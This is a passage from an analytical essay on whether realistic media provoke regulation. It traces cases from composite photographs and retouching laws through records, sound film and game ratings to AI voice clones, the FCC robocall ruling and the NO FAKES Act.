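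The press mostly dealt with such pictures through its own standards. The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code calling for truthfulness and accuracy in 1923, but it didn't stop the *Graphic*, which was founded later. The National Press Photographers Association's current code forbids members to manipulate images in ways that mislead viewers. A photographer who breaks these codes can lose a job or a reputation, but the codes don't deter people who don't care about either, such as the staff of a political campaign.

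The most notorious American political composite targeted Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator from Maryland. Tydings led the committee that examined Joseph McCarthy's claims about communists in the State Department. In July 1950 the committee called these claims "a fraud and a hoax", as Ghosts of DC's *How Joe McCarthy’s Doctored Photo Ended Sen. Millard Tydings in 1950* (2026) recounts. McCarthy's staff then joined a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to the radio to a 1940 photograph of Earl Browder, the American Communist leader, giving a speech, so that Tydings seemed to be listening attentively to Browder. The picture ran in a campaign tabloid shortly before the November election, which Tydings lost to John Marshall Butler.

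Museum of Hoaxes' *The Tydings Affair* adds that a caption acknowledged the picture was a composite, which makes it an early example of a labelled fake that still caused outrage. The case resembles the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, in which many people relied on a fake confession even after a warning. But nobody surveyed Maryland's voters about the caption, so it is not known how many of them read it.

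Steinbauer probably overstates the picture's effect in saying that it defeated Tydings. The Courier News, an Arkansas newspaper, conceded that McCarthy alone might not have swung the election, and reported that Tydings attributed his defeat to the Maryland Democratic Party. Because the result had many causes, this one race can't show how many votes the picture changed.

The official response was slow. According to the U.S. Congress' *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950*, Tydings complained in writing to a Senate committee on 15 December 1950, and the committee took no action. A new subcommittee held hearings from February to April 1951 and submitted its report on 3 August. Its three Democrats and two Republicans called the implications of such tactics "obvious and frightening". Butler kept the seat after the report went to the full committee, whose membership list in the Senate Committee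 on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) includes McCarthy.

No general ban on composite photographs followed, although the case had most of what a forecaster would look for: a famous victim, a persuasive fake, an identifiable culprit and an official finding of wrongdoing. One reason may be that the politicians who would have had to write a ban disagreed about McCarthy. He dismissed the two Republicans' verdict by saying they had supported Tydings's "whitewash" the year before. Another reason may be that the picture was only one part of a smear campaign, so investigators could condemn the campaign without deciding what to do about photographs.

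### Labels on retouched bodies

Studios were already painting over sitters' waists around 1900 to make them look smaller. Laws on the practice came more than a century later and applied to advertising. Israel passed the first in 2012. Since 2013, its advertisers have had to disclose when editing has made a model look thinner, and models have needed medical evidence that they are not underweight. Since October 2017, France has required commercial photographs to carry the words "photographie retouchée" if software has altered a model's figure, with fines of up to €37,500. Norway's rule, in force since July 2022, also covers changes to skin and applies to influencers who are paid to advertise.

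The long delay is strong evidence against the strong form of the threshold claim, that a law will follow realism within a stated period. Digital editing made retouching quicker and more common, but Israel's law owed a good deal to two determined sponsors: Rachel Adatto, a legislator and physician, and Adi Barkan, a fashion photographer who campaigned against dangerously thin models. They presented retouching as a cause of eating disorders, which gave legislators a health problem to solve.

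Legislators want these laws to protect viewers. The model has usually agreed to the picture and been paid for it, so consent explains the laws no better than realism does. New York's new rule on synthetic performers similarly requires a label where there may be no identifiable victim.

The labels don't seem to help viewers much. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed young women fashion advertisements with and without a notice that the images were digitally altered. The notice did not make the women more satisfied with their bodies. When it named the altered parts, women who habitually compared their appearance with others' felt worse, perhaps because it drew their attention to those parts. Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers's 2020 meta-analysis of such experiments found no overall benefit to body image.

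These experiments measure the response to a label, so they can't show whether advertisers now retouch less to avoid printing one. Some may be doing so. When the French rule took effect, the picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting commercial photographs in which someone had altered a model's body shape. Less retouching could be the law's main benefit, but measuring it would require comparing advertisements from before and after the rule, along with the unedited originals.

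### Why the lasting rules are narrow

New York's statute applies when someone uses a person's picture to sell something without that person's written consent. A court can usually establish this without deciding whether the picture is true. The retouching laws do depend on alteration, but only of models' bodies in advertising. Lodge's bill depended on whether a photograph was "untrue", a word that could describe a forgery, a joke or a flattering portrait. Parker had seen a similar difficulty in 1902, when he refused to create a general right but suggested a limited one.

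This gives a forecaster a modest reason to read a bill's definitions before estimating its chances. The four episodes are not a representative sample, because historians write about scares that led to a statute or a colourful failure. A proper base rate would also include the forgotten bills.

Pressure for broader rules may also be stronger today than photographic history suggests. A good composite took equipment, skill and, in Grogin's case, up to twenty source pictures, so relatively few people could make one. In 1911 a prosecutor interrupted Washington's trade in presidential fakes, at least for a while, by warning a photographer. Such informal control works badly when anyone with a phone can make the picture. If access matters more than realism, the decades without a general ban are a weaker guide to AI images than the similarity of the fakes would suggest.

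## Recorded music, sound film and video games

Most records, films and games don't deceive people the way doctored photographs can, because audiences know what they have bought. We can still use these media to test the threshold claim, because they all became far more realistic over time and legislators had decades to react. Realism is judged differently in each medium, for example by how closely a record sounds like a live performance or how closely a game's pictures resemble filmed footage.

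### Edison's tone tests

Between 1915 and 1925, Thomas Edison's company invited Americans to tell a singer from a phonograph at recitals called tone tests. Thompson (1995), in *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity*, describes one at Carnegie Hall in New York on 28 April 1916. About 2,500 people watched the soprano Marie Rappold lean on a phonograph and sing an aria from *Tosca* along with her own record. Sometimes she stopped and the record played on alone, and the audience tried to guess which they were hearing. Later recitals added a "dark scene", in which the lights went down, the singer slipped away, and the lights came up on a phonograph playing by itself. The company put on more than four thousand tone tests between 1915 and 1920.

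Many newspapers reported that nobody could hear a difference between the singer and the record. The *Boston Evening Transcript*'s reviewer wrote in 1915 that listeners had to watch the contralto Christine Miller's lips to tell. A writer in Pittsburgh felt sure they could tell when Rappold was singing in the dark, until the lights came on and she was gone. But Thompson found nearly identical accounts of the Pittsburgh recital in several papers, and some of the same text in a Washington State town two years later, so press agents probably wrote much of the praise. Some critics did hear a difference. One who heard the soprano Anna Case in 1920 called the record lifelike but thought her live tone slightly better.

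The singers also made it harder to tell the live voice from the record. *Is It Live or Is It Edison?* (McKee, 2015) quotes Case as saying in 1972 that she "gave my voice the same quality as the machine". Edison chose singers who could imitate their own records, allowed only a few instruments that recorded well, and used specially made recordings. Modern detection experiments leave the genuine items unchanged, but in a tone test the singer imitated the record, which would lower d' even if the record was mediocre. No d' can be calculated for these tests, because nobody wrote down each listener's guesses.

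Many listeners probably had real trouble telling a good record from a singer who was imitating it. Thompson points out that Edison's Diamond Discs sounded far better than any earlier record. But this falls far short of showing that records had reached the indistinguishability threshold under fair conditions.

Edison used the claim that his recordings were indistinguishable from live performance to sell phonographs. Dealers sent out free invitations and supplied a $295 phonograph for the stage. The Edison Phonograph Monthly (1915), a trade magazine, told dealers they could collect the name and address of practically everyone who came and follow up. But buyers seem to have cared more about who was singing. The rival Victor company, which had Enrico Caruso and most of the other stars, always outsold Edison, and audiences for the tone tests dwindled from 1921.

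Thompson found sarcasm in the press but mentions no demand for a law. In 1916, the *New York Tribune*'s critic joked that opera houses would no longer need to pay large salaries to human beings. This is moderate evidence against the strong form of the threshold claim, in which condemnation follows regardless of what people use the technology for. The evidence would be stronger if records had clearly reached the threshold. The audiences had also agreed to be fooled, so they had little reason to feel wronged.

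*The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) reports that in the early years of broadcasting, radio stations commonly played records to make listeners think musicians were performing live. The federal agencies that supervised radio treated this as deception and required only that stations announce records as records. This rule supports the weak form better than the tone tests do, because an announcement is useful only if listeners might otherwise be mistaken. However, a record probably didn't have to sound very good to pass as live, since early receivers made live musicians sound poor too.

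### Sousa and the composers' royalty

The best-known attack on recorded music came before the tone tests. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa (1906) predicted that children would stop practising once a machine could play for them, and that amateur musicians would disappear. He complained that the machines lacked soul, not that they were too lifelike, and compared them to a marble statue of Eve beside her living daughters.

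Sousa admitted that he also had a personal interest. A manufacturer could buy one copy of a march, make thousands of records or player-piano rolls from it, and pay the composer no royalty. Warfield (2009) argues in *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* that money was Sousa's main motive. People who played his marches at home bought tickets to hear his band, and people who heard the band bought the sheet music. If they became passive listeners, he stood to lose both ticket and sheet music sales.

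In June 1906, Sousa testified to Congress in support of a bill to give composers control over mechanical reproduction. S. T. Cameron, of the American Graphophone Company, replied that his firm had already paid for the sheet music. If he sold Sousa a cornet, Cameron said, he would not expect a royalty every time someone played it. Cameron added that Sousa's own band made records. Sousa answered truthfully that he took no personal part in them, though he profited from the band's fame. One newspaper noticed that the bill would not fix what alarmed Sousa, since it would make phonograph manufacturers pay but leave the phonograph in every home.

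In February 1908 the Supreme Court ruled against the composers' side in *White-Smith v. Apollo*, holding that a perforated piano roll was not a copy of the music under existing law. Congress changed the law a year later with the Copyright Act of 4 March 1909, which let composers decide whether anyone could record their music. Once a composer had permitted one recording, however, anybody else could make another by paying two cents for each copy. Legislators added this compulsory licence because they feared that a single piano-roll company would sign up the publishers and gain a monopoly.

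The royalty was two cents regardless of sound quality. The Act also came four years before the Diamond Disc went on sale, so record quality poorly explains its timing. The weak form concerns uses that draw both public condemnation and a statute, so this case doesn't refute it. Much of the press disagreed with Sousa, and the public liked its talking machines. Composers obtained a statute without a general backlash because they had an organised campaign and a bill, and President Theodore Roosevelt had asked Congress to revise copyright law.

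Sousa became friendlier to recordings as they improved. After meeting Edison in 1923, he credited the phonograph with doing more for musical taste than anything else. By then composers had a right to royalties and an organisation to collect them. This suggests that realism was not what had offended him, since the Diamond Disc sounded more realistic than the cylinders of 1906.

### The cinema musicians' campaign

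The 1909 Act gave nothing to performing musicians. By 1926 about 22,000 of them worked in American cinemas, accompanying silent films, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the union magazine Allegro. Then studios began to put recorded sound on films. A sound system cost a cinema $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost almost $50,000 a year, and owners dismissed their musicians.

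The American Federation of Musicians first tried strikes. In 1927 its members in St. Louis won seven weeks of full pay without playing, but strikes elsewhere failed to stop the layoffs. In October 1929 the union turned to advertising. Time's *Music* described the first advertisement, in which a robot brutally plucks a harp while a muse weeps and a dog howls. Early in 1930 the union began printing coupons that readers could sign to join the Music Defense League. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) quotes a March advertisement in which the union claimed the league had 1,785,229 members after sixty days. Leiter puts the eventual total at more than three million and the cost of the campaign at nearly a million dollars over two years.

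No ban followed, and the union's leaders don't seem to have asked for one. Joseph Weber, its president, told Time that they were not trying to hinder any industry. According to Leiter, Weber thought no technology could be blocked permanently and expected the public to make the final decision. The union's 1928 and 1929 conventions refused even to stop members from making the recordings. So the campaign had an organised sponsor, plenty of money and millions of names, but it gave legislators no proposal to vote on.

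The coupons also exaggerated how much the public cared, since signing one was free and carried no obligation. When a New York newspaper questioned six people, five said they would prefer to have the orchestras back, but people kept buying tickets for sound films. According to Allegro, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. A forecaster who relied on the coupons or the interviews would have expected far more resistance than there was.

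Musicians were divided. *Labor Troubles*, a chapter of film history, notes that the Los Angeles branch of the union expected to gain from film studio work. Losses elsewhere were severe. The chapter cites a 1931 federal report that found sound films had displaced about half of the musicians. Leiter reports that 458 cinemas employed musicians in 1950, down from 4,000 at one time.

Leiter adds that constant improvements in film music weakened the union's position. This fits poorly with either form of the threshold claim. Better sound harmed musicians more by making orchestras easier to replace, but it also gave audiences less reason to miss them. When realism costs workers their jobs but gives customers something they like, customers may become more tolerant as realism increases.

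The union's 1930 appeal to the Federal Radio Commission had failed too, and in 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which forbade the union to force radio stations to hire musicians they didn't need. Time's *The Judiciary* reports that the Supreme Court upheld the law. The union had more success with a recording strike that began in 1942 and ended with record companies paying into a union fund. The musicians had settled for asking to be paid, as composers had before them and as many performers now in dispute with AI companies have.

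### The Production Code and the coming of sound

Hollywood's Production Code contains an explicit argument that realism calls for restriction. The studios' trade association adopted it in March 1930 to limit what films could show of sex, crime and other sensitive subjects. *What is Pre-Code Hollywood?* names its drafters as Martin Quigley, who published a film trade magazine, and Father Daniel Lord, a Catholic priest. *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, 1934) gives their reasoning that a film should have less freedom than a novel on the same subject because "A book describes; a film vividly presents." Film audiences see what appear to be living people rather than words on a page.

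But the drafters also wanted films to have less freedom than plays, and vividness alone can't justify that, because a play has live actors. Their main reason was that a film reached far more people than a play did, of every age and class. They added that the camera could bring a story closer to viewers than a stage could. Their case for restriction rested on both access and realism, but access better explains why they treated films more strictly than plays.

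The arrival of sound seems a natural explanation for the date. *The Jazz Singer*, which had a few short sound scenes, opened in October 1927, and sound had almost taken over the industry by 1930. *A Code to Maintain Social and Community Values* reproduces a passage on the reasons for the new code, which says that sound created new problems of regulation. The passage mentions the dramatic material that films could now present effectively, and the playwrights and stage stars who came to Hollywood with it. These problems concerned what characters could now say more than whether viewers mistook a film for reality.

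Restrictions on film were well established before sound, however. Pennsylvania passed a film censorship law in 1911. In June 1927, a few months before *The Jazz Singer* opened, the studios agreed on a list of subjects to avoid, known as the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)* (1930) also applied to silent films, according to its subtitle. Sound probably made a stricter and more detailed code seem urgent, but the studios were extending rules they already had.

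Sound is a much weaker explanation for the code's enforcement. Studios often got around the code until July 1934, when the association set up a stronger system for approving films before release. Talking pictures had been normal for years by then. The new factor in 1934 was the Legion of Decency, a Catholic campaign whose members pledged to stay away from films that the Church condemned. Maltby gives even this campaign a limited role in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. He argues that the events of July 1934 completed a long negotiation within the industry and with people who claimed cultural authority, and that economics mattered more than the content of films. He also describes self-regulation as a way for the industry to anticipate political censors.

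The code was a private rule, so it counts as governance, not regulation. Later events also count against the strong form, because restrictions loosened as films gained colour, wide screens and better sound. The Supreme Court gave films free-speech protection in 1952, and the industry replaced the code with age ratings in 1968. The weak form fits the evidence better, because the code's drafters clearly thought vividness mattered. But Pennsylvania legislated against silent films, which nobody could mistake for real life, and the weak form can explain that law only if its threshold is so low that almost any moving photograph passes it.

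### Digitised actors and the game ratings

Games provide a clearer comparison over time, because players have fought and shot at things on screens for half a century while the graphics improved enormously. Condemnation began when the graphics were still very crude. In the 1976 arcade game *Death Race*, players drove over stick figures made of white blocks. The makers called the figures gremlins, but critics saw them as pedestrians, and the game caused a national outcry.

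On 9 December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on violent games. Two of the games they discussed used real performers. The fighters in *Mortal Kombat* were digitised images of actors, and a winning player could tear out an opponent's heart. *Night Trap* used filmed scenes of young women whom the player had to protect from intruders. Both games looked more lifelike than the cartoonish ones people were used to, though neither would fool anyone into thinking the violence was real. A supporter of the threshold claim could reasonably argue that a jump in realism prompted the hearings.

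Since 1976, home consoles had also brought games into children's bedrooms, out of their parents' sight. The industry was split as well. Nintendo had removed the blood from its version of *Mortal Kombat* and lost sales to Sega, which had kept it, and Nintendo's representative criticised Sega at the hearing. We can't tell from the hearings how much of the alarm was due to the actors and how much to children's easy access to games.

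Lieberman introduced a bill in February 1994 to create a federal commission on game ratings. That year the industry set up its own Entertainment Software Rating Board, which assigns age ratings such as M, for players aged 17 and over. The bill went no further. Much as in Hollywood, alarm had led an industry to regulate itself, and it took only the threat of legislation.

In 2005, California banned shops from selling or renting certain violent games to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in June 2011, by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games are protected speech and that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. He listed earlier alarms over dime novels, films, comic books and other entertainment.

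California relied on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson linking violent games to aggression. Scalia thought the research showed at most a weak correlation, and noted that Anderson had admitted children showed the same effects after watching Bugs Bunny cartoons. If that is right, making the violence look more real may add little to whatever harm it does. But the finding concerns short-term effects, and doesn't show what years of play in a realistic world might do.

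Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law should be struck down, but only because its definition of a violent game was too vague. He warned the Court against assuming that new games were just like older media. He wrote that their graphics might soon be "virtually indistinguishable from actual video footage", and he expected three-dimensional images and devices that let players feel physical sensations. He left open whether a better-drafted law could survive. He did not predict such a law, but he suggested that greater realism could be a reason to treat games differently.

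The California law is one of the better counterexamples to the weak form. It had public condemnation and a legislature's vote behind it in 2005, and six years later Alito still described graphics indistinguishable from real footage as a future development. The Court's decision to strike the law down doesn't weaken the counterexample, because the weak form concerns what provokes a statute, not whether it survives. A defender of the weak form could set the threshold lower, at the realism of digitised actors, but would need a reason for choosing that level other than the date of the hearings.

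Games have since come much closer to what Alito described. In 2022 people passed off clips from the military game *Arma 3* as footage of the war in Ukraine, and the game's developer published advice on how to recognise them. People objected to the mislabelling, but the episode did not lead to a general campaign against realistic war games.

Regulation since *Brown* has had little to do with graphics. In July 2012 it became illegal for British shops to sell a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone under that age. In January 2013 Australia created an adult category for games, which let adults buy some titles the censors would previously have refused. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes, which give players a random prize, broke gambling law. In 2021 China limited most online play by under-18s to three hours a week.

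In the United States, the largest case of the period was against Epic Games, which agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million to settle Federal Trade Commission complaints about *Fortnite*, a shooting game with cartoon-like characters. The complaints concerned children's privacy and unwanted purchases.

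## Cloned voices and copies of performers

Recordings took work from cinema musicians in the 1920s, but each recording still required hiring an orchestra. Voice-cloning software can now produce a performance that the singer never gave. A US regulator issued a ruling within 18 days of a fake phone call in Joe Biden's voice in 2024, while a federal bill to protect everyone's voice and likeness has not become law after about three years. Convincing fakes prompted both the ruling and the bill, so realism alone can't explain the difference.

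### How software clones a voice

A common method of cloning a voice uses three programs. The first, trained on recordings of thousands of speakers, turns a short sample of the target's speech into a list of numbers describing the voice. The second combines those numbers with new text and calculates which frequencies should sound at each moment, and how loudly. The third turns the result into audio. For songs, people more often use voice conversion, in which someone else sings and software replaces the singer's voice with the target's while keeping the melody and timing.

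The software has learned how voices differ, so it needs only enough of a new voice to distinguish that voice from others. Adobe's VoCo, shown in 2016, needed about 20 minutes of speech. Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, asked for one minute in 2017, and Microsoft's Vall-E, announced in January 2023, used three seconds. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't measure how good the copy is. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners matched a clone to its speaker less often than they matched two real recordings of the same person.

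The amount of audio needed to clone a voice fell from 20 minutes to three seconds, which mainly changed who was at risk. Biden and the rapper Drake were already at risk because hours of their recordings were online, but now anyone who has recorded a voicemail greeting is too.

### Google's phone assistant, 2018

On 8 May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex assistant phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. The assistant's voice was not a copy of any particular person's, but it said "um" and stretched its words as people do. BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" because the assistant pretended to be human. In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) thought the company had been late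 to recognise the problem.

Two days after the demonstration, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. According to SlashGear's *New Google Duplex Details Keep Sneaking Out*, executives later told staff that they had been discussing disclosure well before the event, so the outcry may only have made Google announce it sooner. SiliconANGLE's *Despite critiques, Google pushes ahead with public testing of Duplex talking AI* (2018) reports that public testing went ahead in late June.

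Duplex is fairly good evidence that a lifelike voice can provoke condemnation even when it harms nobody and copies no real person. People objected to the deception, and a promise to disclose seems to have largely met that objection. But nobody outside Google could test the assistant at the conference, and some critics suspected that the company had edited the recordings, so people were condemning a level of realism they had only heard about or seen in a demonstration.

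No law on human-sounding phone assistants followed directly. That September, California passed a law against using undisclosed bots to sell something or sway a vote, but it covers only bots online, and its sponsor had introduced the bill in February, before Google demonstrated Duplex publicly.

### A song in Drake's voice

An anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve" on 4 April 2023. The song imitated Drake and The Weeknd and drew millions of plays before the main streaming services removed it about two weeks later. Universal Music Group, which released both singers' music, objected to the song. Removing it was legally awkward because US copyright protects a particular recording but lets anyone make a new one that sounds similar. Universal's notice to YouTube reportedly relied on a producer's short spoken tag that Ghostwriter had copied into the track.

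Singers already had some protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The court did not require the imitation to involve any particular technology. This protection comes from the right of publicity. *Is This Real?*, a 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the right as covering unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness or voice. The right varies from state to state and is better suited to advertisements than to songs.

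Tennessee, home to much of the American music business, acted first. Its 1984 publicity law covered a person's name and likeness but not their voice, which the ELVIS Act added. Legislators passed the act unanimously, and Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024, 352 days after the song appeared. Roll Call notes that one section protects both recording artists and the music labels that have contracts with them.

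The song's realism probably mattered, since a poor imitation would have found fewer listeners and worried fewer labels. But the Act covers any voice that people can readily identify, including a simulation, even if nobody would mistake it for the real singer. Much of the song's publicity described it as AI-made, so many listeners weren't deceived. The labels complained that people might enjoy an unlicensed Drake song while knowing it was fake.

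### Why the robocall ruling took 18 days

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in a clone of Biden's voice telling them not to vote in it. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the regulator's ruling as following from those calls. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, had started work about ten weeks earlier:

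- Mid-November 2023: The FCC opens an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls.
- 16 January 2024: The period for comments ends.
- 21 January: The fake Biden calls go out.
- 31 January: The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposes making AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.
- 6 February: The FCC warns two companies over the calls.
- 8 February: The commissioners unanimously adopt the ruling, which takes effect at once.

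The commissioners did not need a new law because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Congress had left "artificial" undefined, and Goodwin (2024) notes that the FCC had said in November that its existing rules seemed to cover AI. Twenty-six state attorneys general filed comments in the inquiry (Wilson Sonsini, 2024).

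The commissioners did not need to write a new rule either, which would normally have meant publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that they instead issued a declaratory ruling, which clarifies existing rules. The November inquiry could not have supported a new rule because it had not proposed one.

It is hard to say how much the Biden calls contributed to the FCC's ruling. The ruling doesn't mention them, though Commissioner Geoffrey Starks discussed them in a separate statement. The FCC had already announced its view in November, so it would probably have issued a similar ruling at some point, and the calls most likely affected the date.

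The legal test hardly depended on how realistic the voice was. A mechanical voice is at least as "artificial" as a perfect clone, and the Biden message was also a recording, which the Act covers separately. The clone's quality did matter politically, because a call that nobody mistook for Biden would have alarmed fewer people.

The FCC (2024) announced that its ruling made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but callers may still use them if they follow the existing rules, such as getting consent (JD Supra, 2024). Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA* explains that the ruling lets the FCC fine violators, state attorneys general bring cases and recipients seek compensation. When the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million later that year, it used an older law against falsifying caller ID, which was again the easiest one to use.

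### The NO FAKES Act

Congress had no phrase like "artificial voice" to reinterpret for songs and films. Senators circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023, after "Heart on My Sleeve", and introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and on 20 May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* suggested that the 2026 version might have the best chance yet of passing. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, an account of the bill by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, still opened with the song three years later.

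The bill would give every individual a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Its main provisions are:

- People could sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica, or who offers a tool designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people.
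- An individual who publishes one would owe at least $5,000 per work. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.
- Platforms that receive a valid notice would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible.
- A living person could license the right for up to ten years at a time but not sell it. After death it would pass to heirs for ten years, renewable to a maximum of 70 if they keep using it commercially.
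- News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody would be exempt, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

Labelling the replica as AI-made would be no defence, because the bill treats the wrong as use without consent. Deception does matter for one exemption, since a documentary loses its protection if the replica makes the work look like an authentic recording in which the person took part.

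The phrase "highly realistic" supports the weak form of the threshold claim less than it seems to. It limits what the bill covers, perhaps to keep cartoons and rough caricatures out of court, and the ELVIS Act addresses the same complaint without using that phrase.

Several provisions reflect the interests of organised groups. Record companies with exclusive contracts could sue over copies of their artists. The limits on licences would not apply where a union contract already covers replicas. The 2026 revision added an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions and made technical changes for music streaming, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Under the committee's version, platforms would also not have to police characters that players create inside video games.

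### Consensus in committee, one objection on the floor

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Companies that might have fought it, including YouTube and TikTok, already supported it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had published a letter with more than 16,000 signatures. The RIAA, which represents record labels, welcomed the vote in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) also listed among the supporters the American Medical Association and the American Federation of Musicians, the union that had once campaigned against sound films.

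Although the vote did not show it, four senators, including Ted Cruz, raised concerns in committee, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story reports that he asked whether the bill might cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion. He also offered to keep working on the bill. Blackburn replied that it posed no threat to free speech and would help against scams. Chris Coons, its lead Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

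Civil-liberties groups had made a more detailed case. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that lawful speech loses protection if it fits none of the bill's listed exceptions. Some exceptions depend on phrases such as "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", which courts would have to interpret. Cato cites Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, who told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking a Vermont congresswoman because the advertisement "was not satire". Cruz's worry seems reasonable if a co-sponsor expects the bill to cover political attacks.

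Platforms' incentives are a more serious problem. A platform could owe large damages for leaving an unlawful replica online, but the bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful one. The digital-rights group EFF, which signed a letter against the bill with the American Civil Liberties Union and others, says platforms get no protection when they misjudge whether something is parody. The bill's text largely supports this claim. It limits damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica at all, but not for one that reasonably believed it was satire.

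The sponsors' main reply is a procedure for disputing removals. An uploader can send a counter-notice, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice would owe at least $25,000. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a false claim, so the penalty is a stronger deterrent than Cato acknowledges. But the counter-notice needs a notarised signature, and the platform may still decline to restore the material, so few people would file one over a joke.

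Other criticisms seem weaker. Cato suggests that anyone in an old photograph could shut down a tool that animates pictures, but the bill targets tools made mainly for copying "specifically identified" people without permission. EFF warns that performers could sign away the rights to their faces, but they could not sell those rights while alive, and a licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the uses. EFF is still partly right, because the bill would let companies keep using an authorised replica after the licence expires, within its original terms.

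The bill's fate also depended on issues that had little to do with copied voices. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to pass the bill and children's online safety measures in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Attaching a popular bill to a disputed one can help both pass or stall both. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump the larger package had no realistic path through the Senate.

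The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time. Cruz pointed out that the only major AI-related law this Congress had passed was his own, on sexual images.

### Real actors and an invented one in AI video

So far, disputes over AI video have mostly ended with companies changing their rules. OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a feature that let people opt in to appearing in others' clips, but users also made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed. Cranston raised this with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union and the large talent agencies, saying it had strengthened its safeguards and that it supported the NO FAKES Act. OpenAI had also stopped users from making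 videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 caused a similar dispute in February 2026, when a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely. The film studios' trade association and SAG-AFTRA condemned the model, and Disney sent a legal demand over its characters. ByteDance promised within days to improve its safeguards, but it can weaken that promise later.

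Fakes of Cruise drew different reactions in 2021 and 2026. Chris Umé's 2021 TikTok clips led to a business rather than a dispute, but Umé was a specialist working with a human impersonator, and few others could have matched the result. The 2026 Seedance clip reportedly came from a two-line prompt. Both fakes looked good, but by 2026 anyone could make one, and the studios saw a risk to their films and characters as well as to the actor's face. The Seedance clip also showed a more realistic invented scene, so realism may explain some of the difference, but the ease of making such clips and the threat to the studios' business seem to explain more.

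Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that a UK studio unveiled in September 2025, was not a copy of any one performer. Within days, SAG-AFTRA said Tilly was not an actor but a character made by a program trained on performers' work without permission or pay. State of AI's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* points out that the condemnation came before Tilly had appeared in any film or had an audience, so the union was reacting to the claim that studios were interested in Tilly rather than to a convincing performance.

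Realism still mattered in a weaker sense. Cartoon characters have starred in films for a century without actors treating them as rivals for live roles, but Tilly looked like someone a studio might cast. Nobody yet knew how well Tilly could act or whether audiences could tell Tilly from a human actor.

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the studios, which followed a 118-day strike, already covered synthetic performers. Producers who want to use one in place of a human must notify the union and bargain over it, and replicas of real performers require consent and pay. New York's legislature passed its rule on labelling synthetic performers in advertisements in June 2025, three months before Tilly appeared, so the episode can't have prompted that bill.

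A few disputes have gone to court. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo, accusing it of selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed much of the case but let them continue under several laws, including the state privacy statute that began in 1903 as a response to Abigail Roberson's portrait. As with the robocalls, the victims could use an old law not written for AI.

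### What realism contributed and what organisation contributed

The delays vary far more than the quality of the fakes seems to.

| Event | First concession or official step | New binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duplex demonstration, May 2018 | Google promises disclosure after 2 days | None directly |
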